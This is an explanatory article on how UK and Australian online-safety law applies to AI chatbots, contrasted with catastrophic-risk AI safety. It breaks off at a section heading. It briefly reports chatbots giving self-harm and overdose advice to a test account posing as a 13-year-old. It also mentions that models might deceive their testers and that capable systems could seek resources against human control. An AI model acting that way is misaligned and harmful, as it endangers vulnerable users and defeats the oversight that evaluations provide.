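# Online safety law and AI safety: two meanings of "safety" and how they collide

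## What "online safety" and "AI safety" each refer to

The UK's Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. Six days later, the UK government opened the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill, lists cabinet minister Michelle Donelan as a sponsor, and she also launched the formal preparations for the summit.

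In the Act, "safety" means protecting people from harms they may encounter on internet services, such as images of child abuse, threats, encouragement to self-harm, and strangers who contact children. A law of this kind and its regulator together form an online-safety regime. The UK's regulator is Ofcom, which also oversees broadcasting and telecoms. At the summit, "safety" meant preventing harm from AI systems, above all severe harm from the most capable ones, such as help with a biological weapon or a system that its operators can no longer control. The two uses developed separately. Since 2024, governments and regulators have extended online-safety regimes to chatbots, so the companies that make them are now accountable for both kinds of safety.

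### Online safety

The vocabulary of online safety began inside companies, where "trust and safety" is the function that sets and enforces rules on what users post and do. eBay, the auction site, used the phrase in a 1999 press release for a programme that gave customers support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. "Trust" there covered users' trust in one another and in the company, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, and "safety" meant keeping users safe. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, ties the rise of the function to commercial pressure as eBay grew from a startup into a public company. By the mid-2010s, the largest social media firms had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work. Much of this work concerns products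 that are working as intended, such as a messaging app that delivers a threat from one user to another.

Governments began using the word later. Australia created a Children's eSafety Commissioner in 2015, at first mainly to deal with the cyberbullying of children. The UK government published an Internet Safety Strategy green paper in 2017, followed by the *Online Harms White Paper* in April 2019. The white paper proposed a regulator and promised that the UK would be the first country with a framework covering such a wide range of harms.

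In June 2020 an MP asked when the "Online Harms Bill" would arrive. That December, the UK government's full response on the *Online Harms White Paper* (2020) promised the bill under a new name, the "Online Safety Bill". The ministers' foreword doesn't explain the change, which Techdirt's *UK Now Calling Its 'Online Harms Bill' The 'Online Safety Bill'* (2021) treated as cosmetic.

The government probably replaced "harms" with "safety" in the bill's title because "safety" was the older word, ministers had a slogan built on it, and governments like titles that state a promise rather than a problem. The 2017 green paper already had "safety" in its title. In *Internet* (2020), the digital minister, Caroline Dinenage, answered an MP's question about the "Online Harms Bill" by saying that the government wanted the UK to be "the safest place to be online". This explanation is an inference from the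 wording of the documents, and "harms" remained in official use for a time. In May 2021, the civil servant who appeared beside Dinenage at a parliamentary hearing, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Freedom of expression online* (2021), still had the title of director for security and online harms.

The idea behind the bill came from Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped to create Ofcom. They compared a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park. The owner of a bar is not responsible for each remark a customer makes, but must take reasonable care that people are safe there. British law calls this a duty of care, and employers have owed one to their staff under the Health and Safety at Work Act since 1974. Most debate about social media at the time was over whether a platform was a publisher, liable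 for everything on it, or a mere carrier. Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, thought this the wrong starting point because it leads to a dispute over every item of content, and platforms carry far too many items for that.

Online, the premises are software and staffing, including what the feed promotes, who can message whom, and how much the company spends on enforcing its own rules. Companies choose all of these, so in Woods and Perrin's scheme they should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable risks of their choices. The regulator would enforce the duty much as a pollution inspector would. It would work with companies, users and civil society to agree on a test for a given harm. The company would run the test, spend money to reduce the harm, and test again. If the harm did not fall, or the company refused to cooperate, the regulator would impose penalties. It would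 not rule on single posts, and individuals would have no right to bring complaints to it.

Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary who produced the 2019 White Paper, told a House of Lords inquiry in November 2026 that the choice had been between this approach and a list of dos and don'ts. In his view, a list goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. In the same transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Woods defends the approach but regrets that Ofcom's codes of practice concentrate on takedown systems and age verification, two things the Act specifically mentioned.

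Carnegie UK Trust had already objected in *Is the regime systemic?* that the draft bill contained no single overarching duty of care. In *Treating the symptoms or the disease?*, Nash and Felton (2024) conclude that the finished Act regulates some aspects of platform design, but that a "legacy focus on content controls" holds it back. "Systems, not content" therefore describes the proposal better than the law. The proposal has still spread beyond the UK. Australia's government announced a "digital duty of care" in November 2024, in response to a review that recommended making services take reasonable steps against foreseeable harms (UTS, 2026).

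### AI safety

The term "AI safety" was first used by researchers, many of whom were worried about malfunctions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues with setting the field's early technical agenda. That paper was about "unintended and harmful behavior" in badly designed systems. In one of its examples, a designer tells a robot to clean the floor but forgets to mention a vase, and the robot knocks the vase over because that is the quickest way across the room.

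Researchers worry that the kind of mistake that breaks a vase could do serious harm in a system that can carry out long plans without supervision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a sufficiently capable system would have reason to gather resources whatever its final goal, since resources help with almost anything, and that this could set it against the people around it. Researchers call the result loss of control. They also worry about deliberate misuse, where the system does what its user wants, but the user wants to spread a disease or attack a power grid.

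Both fall under what the field calls catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills great numbers of people or disables something a whole society depends on. Work on biased algorithms or privacy also aims to prevent harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people in the field often treat it as marginal. "Catastrophic-risk AI safety" is the clearer name for the narrow sense.

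The summit put the narrow sense at the centre of government policy, though its briefing starts with the broad one. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that AI safety has no agreed definition and is best understood as preventing and reducing harms from AI. It counts harms to individuals as well as to nations, and psychological harms as well as physical ones. On that definition, a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm is an AI safety problem. The document then narrows the agenda to misuse and loss of control at the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It leaves misinformation, bias and mass automation to other national and international processes to avoid duplicating their work. The organisers wanted a focused two-day discussion among about 100 participants, so their agenda does not amount to a settled theory of AI safety.

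The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. At the summit, the UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, the first of several government bodies that test advanced models.

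### Two typical cases

A typical online safety case involves a video app recommending one pro-anorexia clip after another to a 13-year-old. In AI safety, a typical case is a frontier model giving a would-be attacker the steps missing from a plan to grow a dangerous pathogen.

The causes differ. Other users made the clips and the company's ranking software delivered them, so the harm comes from both the content and the design of the service. In the pathogen case, the danger comes from what the model can do combined with a person willing to use it, whereas loss of control does not require such a person.

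The 13-year-old is both the user and the victim, whereas the pathogen's victims would mostly be people who had never used the model. UK law is concerned with cases like the first. *How do we understand online harms?* (2024), an article in the Journal of Media Law, describes the British conception of harm as narrow, confined to physical and psychological harm to individuals. Woods and Perrin had wanted the duty to also cover harms to national security, to democracy and to people who do not use the service.

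Online harm is also common enough to measure. A 2019 survey cited in the UK government's response found that 23% of 12- to 15-year-olds had seen or experienced bullying, abuse or threats online in the previous year. In the same year the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, confirmed such material in 132,730 of the roughly 260,000 reports it assessed. Regulators can use figures like these to check whether a law is working. The chair of the Lords inquiry opened the November 2026 session with an Ofcom finding of no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child-safety duties took effect. Wright replied that the lack of change might mean the harms were multiplying as fast as the response. AI safety has no comparable annual rate for pathogens built with a model's help, and a lack of incidents with last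 year's models is weak evidence about the safety of much stronger ones.

Online safety, like catastrophic-risk AI safety, has to deal with uncertain evidence. Woods and Perrin concede that most research on social media shows correlation with harm at best, and that controlled trials are nearly impossible because companies change their software so often, sometimes more than once a day. They therefore relied on the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act before the science is settled if there is good reason to expect harm.

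Evidence about the pathogen case has to come mainly from testing the model. Evaluators set it dangerous tasks, or pose as ill-intentioned users, and see how far it gets. These tests show what a model can do, but not whether anyone will try it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers also doubt that watching a model's behaviour will be enough once models can deceive their testers. People in both fields therefore ask for action before they have proof. Online-safety advocates can point to many injured people but have trouble establishing the cause. AI-safety researchers have no past cases of the pathogen scenario to check their account against, though they can describe the cause in some detail.

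The video app's owner can change the ranking system immediately, Ofcom can fine the company if it does not, and parents can switch on controls. Dinenage estimated in 2021 that roughly 70% of parents knew about these controls but had not necessarily used them. Acting late still helps children who use the app later. Parents can do nothing about the pathogen, and acting late may be useless. The model's developers, before release, and governments with expertise in biological weapons are best placed to prevent it. The Bletchley Declaration accordingly gives frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

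Many real cases fall between these typical ones. Disinformation is the clearest example, since both fields have claimed it. In 2020 the UK government's plan for online-safety law listed lies about vaccines among the harms it would address. In 2023 the Bletchley Declaration expressed special concern that frontier AI might amplify disinformation, even though the summit's briefing had assigned misinformation to other processes. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), one of the summit's discussions covered election disruption along with "crime and online safety".

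Before the Online Safety Act passed, the government dropped its plan for duties on content that is lawful but harmful to adults. In Westminster Brief's *Online Harassment* (2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that platforms' duties to remove illegal content cover disinformation only where it "amounts to illegal content". Most false claims about vaccines are legal, so these duties do not apply to them.

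## How the UK Online Safety Act applies to chatbots

The Online Safety Act regulates particular types of internet service and has no separate category for chatbots. A company that runs a chatbot has duties under the Act only if its product fits a definition that Parliament wrote with social networks, search engines and pornography sites in mind. Many chatbots do, but a private conversation with a simulated friend may not, even though it is one of the uses that most worries people who work on child safety. In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers powers to change this, and most of the practical questions now depend on how ministers use those powers.

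### The three routes into the Act

The Online Safety Act defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which content that one user generates, uploads or shares "may be encountered by another user". Social networks and video games with chat windows meet this definition, but an ordinary chatbot does not, because no other user sees the conversation.

The Online Safety Act defines a search service as an internet service that is, or includes, a search engine. Ofcom takes a search engine to mean a tool that lets a person search more than one website or database. On that reading, a shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own catalogue is not a search service.

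The last way the Act can apply to a chatbot is through its rules on pornography. A company that publishes pornographic images, video or audio must use "highly effective" age assurance, a reliable method of estimating or verifying a user's age, so that children cannot normally reach the material. These rules do not cover text, so written sexual role-play does not bring a chatbot under this part of the Act.

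Ofcom applied these definitions to AI in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It wrote the letter after several incidents. In one, an American teenager died after forming a relationship with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character. In another, users of a chatbot platform made "virtual clones" of real people, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British children who had died. The platform was a user-to-user service because users had made the clones and other users could talk to them.

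According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not regulate a chatbot if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and cannot generate pornographic content. All three conditions must hold. Ofcom added that it could act only on harms the Act covers, and that any change to its powers was up to government and Parliament.

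### Four chatbots

Companion chatbots are designed to simulate a friend, partner or character in continuing conversation. The Act does not apply to a companion chatbot that talks to one person at a time, answers only from what its model has learned, and cannot produce pornography. If such a chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old to stop eating, Ofcom would have no power under the Act to investigate. The company would have had no duty under the Act to consider that risk beforehand or to find out the user's age.

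If the company then adds web search, the same product becomes a search service. Ofcom gives the example of a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. The company must now assess the risk of harmful content and take measures against it, even if the conversation about food is unchanged. It is less certain how far the duties apply to that conversation, because they concern "search content", and a reply that the model composes without searching may not count. Ofcom's letter classifies the service as a whole rather than each reply.

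A third version has no search but lets several friends talk to the chatbot together. Ofcom treats this group chat as a user-to-user service, whether the chatbot is the whole product or a small part of a larger one. A feature for sharing the chatbot's replies with other users also makes it a user-to-user service. If a user copies a reply out of the closed version and posts it on a social network, the network has to treat it like any other post, and the chatbot's maker still has no duties.

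The fourth chatbot makes pornographic images for one user at a time. Its provider must use highly effective age assurance to keep children out. This duty is much narrower than those on user-to-user and search services, which must assess and reduce risks. If it is the only duty that applies, the company does not have to examine whether adults are using the chatbot to make illegal images of people they know.

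Two products can therefore pose the same risk to a child but have quite different legal positions because only one has a search function. This follows from the Act's definitions, but it is a strange result for a law whose designers wanted companies to answer for the foreseeable risks of their choices. The gap is probably widest for companion apps, since general-purpose assistants now commonly search the web.

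### Whether a company's own bot produces "user-generated content"

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a Lords committee that the Act covers chatbots. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a republished record of the proceedings, shows that this did not reassure peers who wanted stronger law. One peer described a test in which the Online Safety Act Network, a group that follows how the Act is working, opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old. Within two minutes the chatbot was giving advice on how to self-harm "safely", and within 40 minutes it had listed pills for an overdose. The peer complained that chatbots have varied functions that the Act does not clearly cover.

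The law firm Lewis Silkin took the opposite view from Dawes, and more firmly, telling clients in *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) that standalone chatbots were not in scope. The two positions are compatible if Dawes meant chatbots with search or sharing and the firm meant chatbots with neither. But there is a harder underlying disagreement about who generates a chatbot's words.

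The definition of a user-to-user service depends on content being generated, uploaded or shared "by a user". When somebody makes a character and puts it in a public library for others to talk to, Ofcom treats everything the character produces as user-generated content. It treats any AI output that a user shares the same way. In both cases a user has done one of the things listed in the definition.

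When a company runs its own chatbot, it is debatable whether the user or the company generates the replies. The user arguably does, by writing the prompt and using the model as a tool, like a photo filter. But the company trained the model, wrote its standing instructions and can quickly change its behaviour, so the reply looks more like the company's own content. Section 55 of the Act gives the second reading some support, because a bot can count as a user in its own right only if the provider does not control it.

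In the group chat, the friends' own messages are enough to make the service user-to-user, so the company certainly has duties. But if its bot posts something illegal unprompted, it is hard to identify a user who generated or shared it, and the duties on illegal content may not extend to that message. In the closed companion app, even if the user does generate the bot's replies, no other user can encounter them, so they do not make the service user-to-user.

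Parliament has since avoided deciding whether AI services already count as user-to-user services. The 2026 amendment discussed below allows ministers to bring them within that definition "so far as that is not already the case".

### What a regulated provider has to do

A chatbot provider regulated as a user-to-user or search service must first carry out a risk assessment of how likely its users are to encounter illegal content and how the service's design affects that likelihood. For the group-chat companion, the assessment would need to consider whether the bot might encourage suicide and whether adults could use the groups to approach children. In its 2024 letter, Ofcom told companies to finish their first assessment of illegal harms by mid-March 2025.

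The provider must then put proportionate measures in place against the risks it has found. Ofcom publishes codes of practice listing measures that providers can take to meet their duties. Those it highlighted for AI companies in 2024 included naming a person accountable for compliance and having a moderation team with enough staff and training to take illegal posts down quickly.

The provider must also protect children from some lawful but harmful content, which is legal to publish but restricted for some users, such as posts promoting eating disorders. Where a service allows the most harmful kinds of material, Ofcom recommends highly effective age assurance to keep children away from it. The provider also needs a reporting and complaints process that people can find and use. If a company fails in these duties, Ofcom can take enforcement action, which may include a fine.

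Most of these measures suit posts better than conversations. Taking down a post protects everybody who has not yet seen it, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who has already read it by the time anyone complains. Training the model to refuse, filtering its output and testing it with difficult users would help, because this work is done before the reply appears. AI developers already do this work and call it safety, but they borrowed little of it from trust and safety teams.

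Ofcom's codes are moving somewhat in this direction. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) announced a new code on proactive technology and amendments to four existing codes. Murray, the online safety minister, laid them before Parliament on 16 November. They recommend hash matching, in which software compares content with a database of known illegal material. This does little against a newly generated image, which is in no database. The new recommendation that relevant providers use technology to detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images is therefore more relevant to AI.

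Whether the Act itself obliges companies to look for illegal material before anyone reports it is still disputed. Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee that examined the draft bill, told the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that it does, because section 10 contains a duty to prevent users from encountering such material. He said Ofcom had denied this obligation in written evidence. On Collins's reading, a chatbot provider has to build prevention into its product, while on the reading he attributes to Ofcom, much of what the provider must do depends on which measures the codes recommend.

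### Section 216A: the power over illegal AI content

On 16 February 2026 the government promised to close what it called a loophole and bring chatbot providers under the Act's illegal-content duties. The promise followed an Ofcom investigation into sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. To implement it, Parliament gave ministers the power to write the rules later. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, adds this power to the Online Safety Act as section 216A.

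Section 216A allows the Secretary of State to amend any provision of the Online Safety Act, except its definition of "harm", to reduce two kinds of risk to individuals in the UK. One is illegal AI-generated content. The other is the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which are crimes listed in the Act that services must take particular steps against. The second includes cases where nothing the chatbot writes is illegal in itself. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot to write a polite letter from a bank, then use it to commit fraud.

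An "AI service" is any internet service, or part of one, that can generate AI content, regardless of how much of the service's content is AI-generated. The closed companion chatbot therefore falls within the power. A model that someone downloads and runs on a home computer probably does not, because no internet service is generating the content.

Regulations could give AI services the same or similar duties on illegal content as social networks and search engines have. They could also take a duty that social networks have only for priority offences and apply it to all illegal content. Ministers could require providers to report child sexual abuse material, pay fees to Ofcom and answer its demands for information, and they could let Ofcom fine providers. The rules could cover services based abroad if they have links to the UK, and ministers could exempt particular kinds of service altogether.

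The power in section 216A covers the Act's duties on illegal content but not its separate duties to protect children from lawful but harmful content. Encouraging suicide is a crime, so regulations could require a companion app to prevent it. But flattering a teenager into talking to nobody else is not a crime, and neither is most advice about extreme dieting. If regulations under section 216A were the only new rules, the chatbot that told the 14-year-old to stop eating might still be lawful.

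The power also partly overlaps with work on catastrophic AI risk. Terrorism offences are priority offences, so ministers could require a provider to reduce the risk that its model helps someone plan an attack, which AI safety institutes also test for. But the power covers only harm to individuals in the UK, and for AI misuse it works through a list of existing crimes. It is therefore poorly suited to loss of control, which could happen without any person committing an offence.

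As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under section 216A. Section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act requires them to lay a progress report before Parliament by 31 December unless they lay draft regulations first. Until regulations take effect, Ofcom's three conditions from 2025 still describe which chatbots are outside the Act.

### The chatbot offence that did not become law

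Law firms have given clients conflicting accounts of the Crime and Policing Act. Clyde & Co, in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and Wiggin both say the Act creates a criminal offence of developing or making available a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, published in June 2026, still treats the offence as a proposal.

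The Act does not include the chatbot offences proposed by Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded the children's charity 5Rights. The Lords adopted them on 18 March against the government's wishes, so the House of Commons Library (2026) lists them among the non-government amendments, and the power to amend the Online Safety Act among the government's own. On 14 April ministers asked the Commons to reject the offences and offered a substitute, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

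Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the offences, but they voted against doing so by 121 to 115, according to the official division record, UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The offences were dropped, and the government's substitute became the progress report in section 249. Clyde & Co and Wiggin probably relied on a version of the bill from late March or early April. RPC was right that the offence was not yet law but seems to have missed that the proposal had already been defeated.

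One of the proposed offences, as set out in Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, would have covered creating or supplying a chatbot that produces tactics or target selection for terrorism, language promoting it, or content that "threatens national security". It would also have covered supplying a chatbot without assessing it for these risks. On its face, this wording could have caught the maker of almost any general-purpose chatbot, since determined users can usually trick one into producing something it should not.

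David Hanson, the Home Office minister in the Lords, argued that the two sides shared an aim and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it. Kidron replied that chatbots were already grooming and coercing children and that she had been "met with process, not action", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the April debate. She also objected that the government's planned regulations did not cover enforcement or redress.

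Her objection about enforcement does not apply to the power itself, which expressly covers Ofcom's enforcement powers and financial penalties. It may apply to the regulations the government eventually writes, since ministers can use as much or as little of the power as they like. Her objection about redress is stronger. Regulations could require companies to run complaints procedures, but nothing in section 216A provides for an outside body to take up an individual family's case.

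The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains two narrower offences. Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for use in creating purported intimate images of a person. Another provision, described in the government's factsheet on the Act, criminalises AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Both offences target tools built or altered for these purposes. The government has left general-purpose chatbots that sometimes produce illegal material to future regulations.

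### Section 214A and the plans for under-16s

The other new power covers a wider range of harms but applies only to children. It comes from the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, which also became law at the end of April and added section 214A to the Online Safety Act. Ministers can use it to make providers of specified internet services prevent or restrict access by children under a specified age, either to a whole service or to a single feature.

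The purpose of section 214A is to protect children from "a risk of harm (including harm presented by content)", and the content need not be illegal. Parliament's examples of possible restrictions include limits on hours of use, contact from strangers, live video and features that reveal a child's location. Chatbots are not among the examples, but the term "specified internet services" is broad enough to cover them. Ministers could bar under-16s from companion apps, or allow them to use the apps with a feature such as romantic role-play switched off. Section 214A is therefore a better fit for the dieting and dependence cases that section 216A does not cover.

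Both powers moved through Parliament very quickly. In *Another Software Update to Online Safety* (March 2026), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation called the pace "striking" and wrote that he had learned of the section 214A proposal minutes after publishing a note on earlier amendments to the same Act.

The government's immediate plan is to ban social media for under-16s. In its *Fact sheet* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport promises the first regulations before the end of 2026 and expects the changes to take effect in spring 2027. The statutory timetable would allow ministers until the middle of 2027 to lay the first draft. The ban will follow Australia's model, which included Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and X. WhatsApp and Signal are to stay available. On other services, such as games, under-16s will face restrictions on livestreaming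 and contact with strangers, and both features will be off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds.

*UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the morning of the June announcement that ministers were expected to include curbs on AI chatbots. The department deals with chatbots separately from the social media ban, and no standalone chatbot is among the platforms it names. The ban would still affect some chatbot use indirectly, because under-16s who lose Snapchat would also lose My AI, the chatbot inside it. The ban would not affect Google's Gemini, which is a separate product. A peer told the Lords that 31% of under-18s use My AI and 32% use Gemini.

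### What Ofcom has found

Ofcom published figures on children's chatbot use on 24 November 2026, in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the adult figure as 64% and reports that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so every day. The two accounts disagree about the 81% figure, which Telecompaper applies only to ages 11 to 17.

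Of the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. If the 81% applies to the whole age range, about 7% of children online use a chatbot for company, which is still a large number of children. The 9% could understate personal use, because a child who asks a homework bot for advice about a friend may not think of that as company. The survey also relies on self-reports and cannot show whether any of the children came to harm.

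On the same day, the regulator published a discussion paper about AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. A child may come to rely on a chatbot that is attentive, remembers earlier conversations and offers constant reassurance, without ever receiving a message that a moderator would remove. Researchers do not yet know how often this happens or how it affects children. If such reliance proves common, a law built around items of content will be hard to apply to it, and checking replies one at a time will not detect it.

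On the services the Act already covers, children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly after nine months of the child-safety duties. This finding probably comes from Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first of the reports that the Act requires Ofcom to produce at least every three years. The Lords committee heard Jeremy Wright's explanation for this, that the harms may be multiplying, and at least one other.

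Lorna Woods put more weight on timing. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that the codes arrived late and enforcement is only beginning, so the regime is still difficult to judge. She also thought she had overestimated how far Ofcom would go without explicit instructions in the legislation. Collins blamed Ofcom's interpretation of its powers, and Wright agreed that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take.

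If the delay is the main cause, exposure should start to fall as Ofcom brings more cases, even if the law does not change. If Ofcom's caution is the main cause, exposure will stay roughly where it is until Ofcom demands more of companies or Parliament forces it to. Nine months of data is too little to show which is the main cause. This matters for chatbots because section 216A would put them under the same regulator, with much the same duties and enforcement powers. Woods warned the committee that replacing the framework with something entirely new would give companies less reason to comply with the existing rules.

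## How Australia's eSafety Commissioner regulates AI companions and generative AI

Australian law covers closed companion chatbots, which the UK's Online Safety Act misses. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 applies whether or not one user can encounter what another has posted. It divides the online industry into eight sections, one of which, "designated internet services", includes most websites and apps that are neither social networks nor messaging services. *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025), published by eSafety, the office of eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant, classifies services that let people generate material with machine learning models as designated internet services.

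The eSafety Commissioner's enforceable rules for AI companions and generative AI cover kinds of material, such as pornography or encouragement to self-harm. A chatbot that made a lonely child dependent on it without producing any such material would probably not have broken these rules. In November 2026 Parliament passed a law that also begins to address dependence.

### From expectations to penalties

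eSafety's mildest tool is a government document called the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which describes reasonable steps that services should take to keep Australians safe. Under the 2021 Act, falling short of an expectation carries no fine, but eSafety can compel a company to explain itself. It sends a notice with detailed questions, either once or at regular intervals, and can publish a summary of the answers. Apple, Google, Meta and four other providers, for example, must report every six months for two years on how they deal with child sexual exploitation. A company that fails to comply with a notice risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day.

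Companies must follow industry codes. If a company breaches a code, eSafety can direct it to comply, and can go to court if the company ignores the direction. Industry standards are stronger. The Commissioner writes them herself, the government tables them in Parliament, and eSafety can take a company to court for a breach without first directing it to comply.

Both carry a maximum penalty of 30,000 "penalty units" for an individual and five times that for a corporation. At A$330 a unit, the value in December 2025, a corporation could pay up to A$49.5 million for each contravention.

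### How industry drafts a code

Industry associations write the codes. The Commissioner can register a draft only if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If she refuses, she can write a standard instead, so the associations know they may lose control of the text if their draft is weak. In 2023 Inman Grant refused the industry's draft on illegal material for designated internet services, and eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) replaced it.

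In July 2024, Inman Grant told the industry to start work on the codes for material that is lawful for adults but unsuitable for children. According to eSafety, one of its main objections to an earlier draft was that the measures on companion chatbots did not cover companions inside social media and messaging services. The industry submitted its final drafts on 4 July 2025, and eSafety registered the last six of the nine codes on 9 September. The social media code now requires a separate risk assessment for any companion chatbot feature, as eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) sets out.

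Inman Grant presented the codes as a success for shared regulation. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, she said the public could be confident that the codes contained what the industry itself considered proportionate and feasible. A critic could object to the codes for the same reason. Large platforms already used many of the measures, so the codes probably demand most from small companies that had done little, and such companies often make companion apps.

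### Illegal material

The 2024 standard covers the worst categories of material in Australia's classification system, including child sexual exploitation, promotion of terrorism, and instruction in serious crime. It applies to text as well as images, and to AI-generated material as well as real recordings. A companion app that generates a sexual scene involving a child has therefore produced illegal material, even though no real child appears in it.

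Companion providers must report both known and new child abuse material. Hash matching finds only known material, so to find new material a company has to examine what its users ask for and what its models produce. Nearly all the abuse material a generative model produces is new, so detecting new material is much more important for a chatbot than for a photo-storage site.

The standard has specific rules for "high impact" generative AI services and for sites that distribute models. The children's code for designated internet services uses the same two categories but defines them in its own way. Its risk tiers determine which companies must check their users' ages.

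### How the tiers work

The Age-Restricted Material Codes came fully into force on 9 March 2026, although app stores had until September to assess their risks. The code that covers standalone AI companions is eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025). It calls a service high impact if people can use it to generate any of five kinds of restricted material:

- online pornography
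- other highly explicit sexual material
- self-harm material
- high-impact violence
- instruction in violence

A service escapes the high-impact category if its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial".

The provider of a high-impact service assesses how likely Australian children are to use it to generate each of five kinds of material. A high risk puts the service in Tier 1 for that kind, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3. The assessment must consider the ages of likely users, the purpose and scale of the service, and any existing protections. A service whose main purpose is to produce one of the five kinds is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind.

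A Tier 1 provider must check ages, where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable, before a person can enter the service or generate the material. A Tier 2 provider must either check ages or build controls that prevent the output, while regularly testing its models and correcting the failures it finds. The code's part on generating material places no such duty on Tier 3 providers.

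Suppose a companion app offers friendship and romance, and will move on to explicit sex if the user asks. Sex may not be its main purpose, but if teenagers use the app and nothing stops them from starting these scenes, the risk is high. The app is then in Tier 1 for sexual material and must check ages. If it also has a filter that catches most, but not all, encouragement to self-harm, it might be in Tier 2 for that material, where better output controls would be enough. A company that has to build an age check anyway may prefer to put it at the entrance, which would satisfy the age-check duty for all five kinds of material.

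The result can be different for a general-purpose chatbot built on similar technology. Its maker may forbid erotica, train the model to refuse requests for it, and filter what gets through. If a persistent 15-year-old could still sometimes get tips on hiding an eating disorder, the maker might assess the risk of self-harm material as moderate. It could then skip age checks as long as it blocked such outputs, kept testing, and fixed the problems it found. If the company later launched an adult mode with explicit role-play, it would have to reassess the risk and would probably need to check users' ages before letting anyone use that mode.

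eSafety's definition of self-harm material includes encouragement of eating disorders. A closed companion app that told a 14-year-old to stop eating would therefore come under the Australian code, whereas Ofcom has no power over the same app. Web search, which can bring a chatbot into the UK Act, mainly affects which Australian rules apply.

The output controls in Tier 2 also resemble work that AI developers already call safety. Unlike most online-safety rules, the code accepts these controls as a full alternative to keeping children out.

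The code's main weakness is that companies assess their own risk. They must use reasonable criteria and record their reasons, but a company that wants to avoid age checks has an incentive to rate its risk as moderate when an outsider would rate it high. eSafety can request a compliance report that includes the risk assessment, but the first report cannot be due until the code has been in effect for a year, which for companion apps means March 2027 at the earliest.

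Adults keep their access to legal material. Services can choose their own method of age assurance and need not ask for government identity documents, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). But eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* says the method must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable, and that a pornography site can no longer rely on a button that says "I am 18 years or older".

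### Companies that supply models to others

Many companion apps run on models made by someone else. The code treats a business that supplies models for other companies' products as an "enterprise" service and puts it in Tier 3 without an assessment. The duty to check ages or control outputs therefore falls on the maker of the app the child uses. This is sensible where the maker can filter prompts and replies, but it works less well where a small company lacks the staff or access to correct a model. The code's guidance accepts that such a company will have to rely on other available measures.

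Sites where users upload models for others to download have lighter duties. Their terms must make clear that customers have to obey Australian content law, and the sites must enforce those terms and give the public a way to report problems. They do not have to assess the risk of each model or check ages. Under the code, a site's service does not include what a downloaded model generates on someone's home computer. A teenager with a capable computer can therefore get round most of these rules, although this takes more effort than opening an app.

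### The notices to four companion apps

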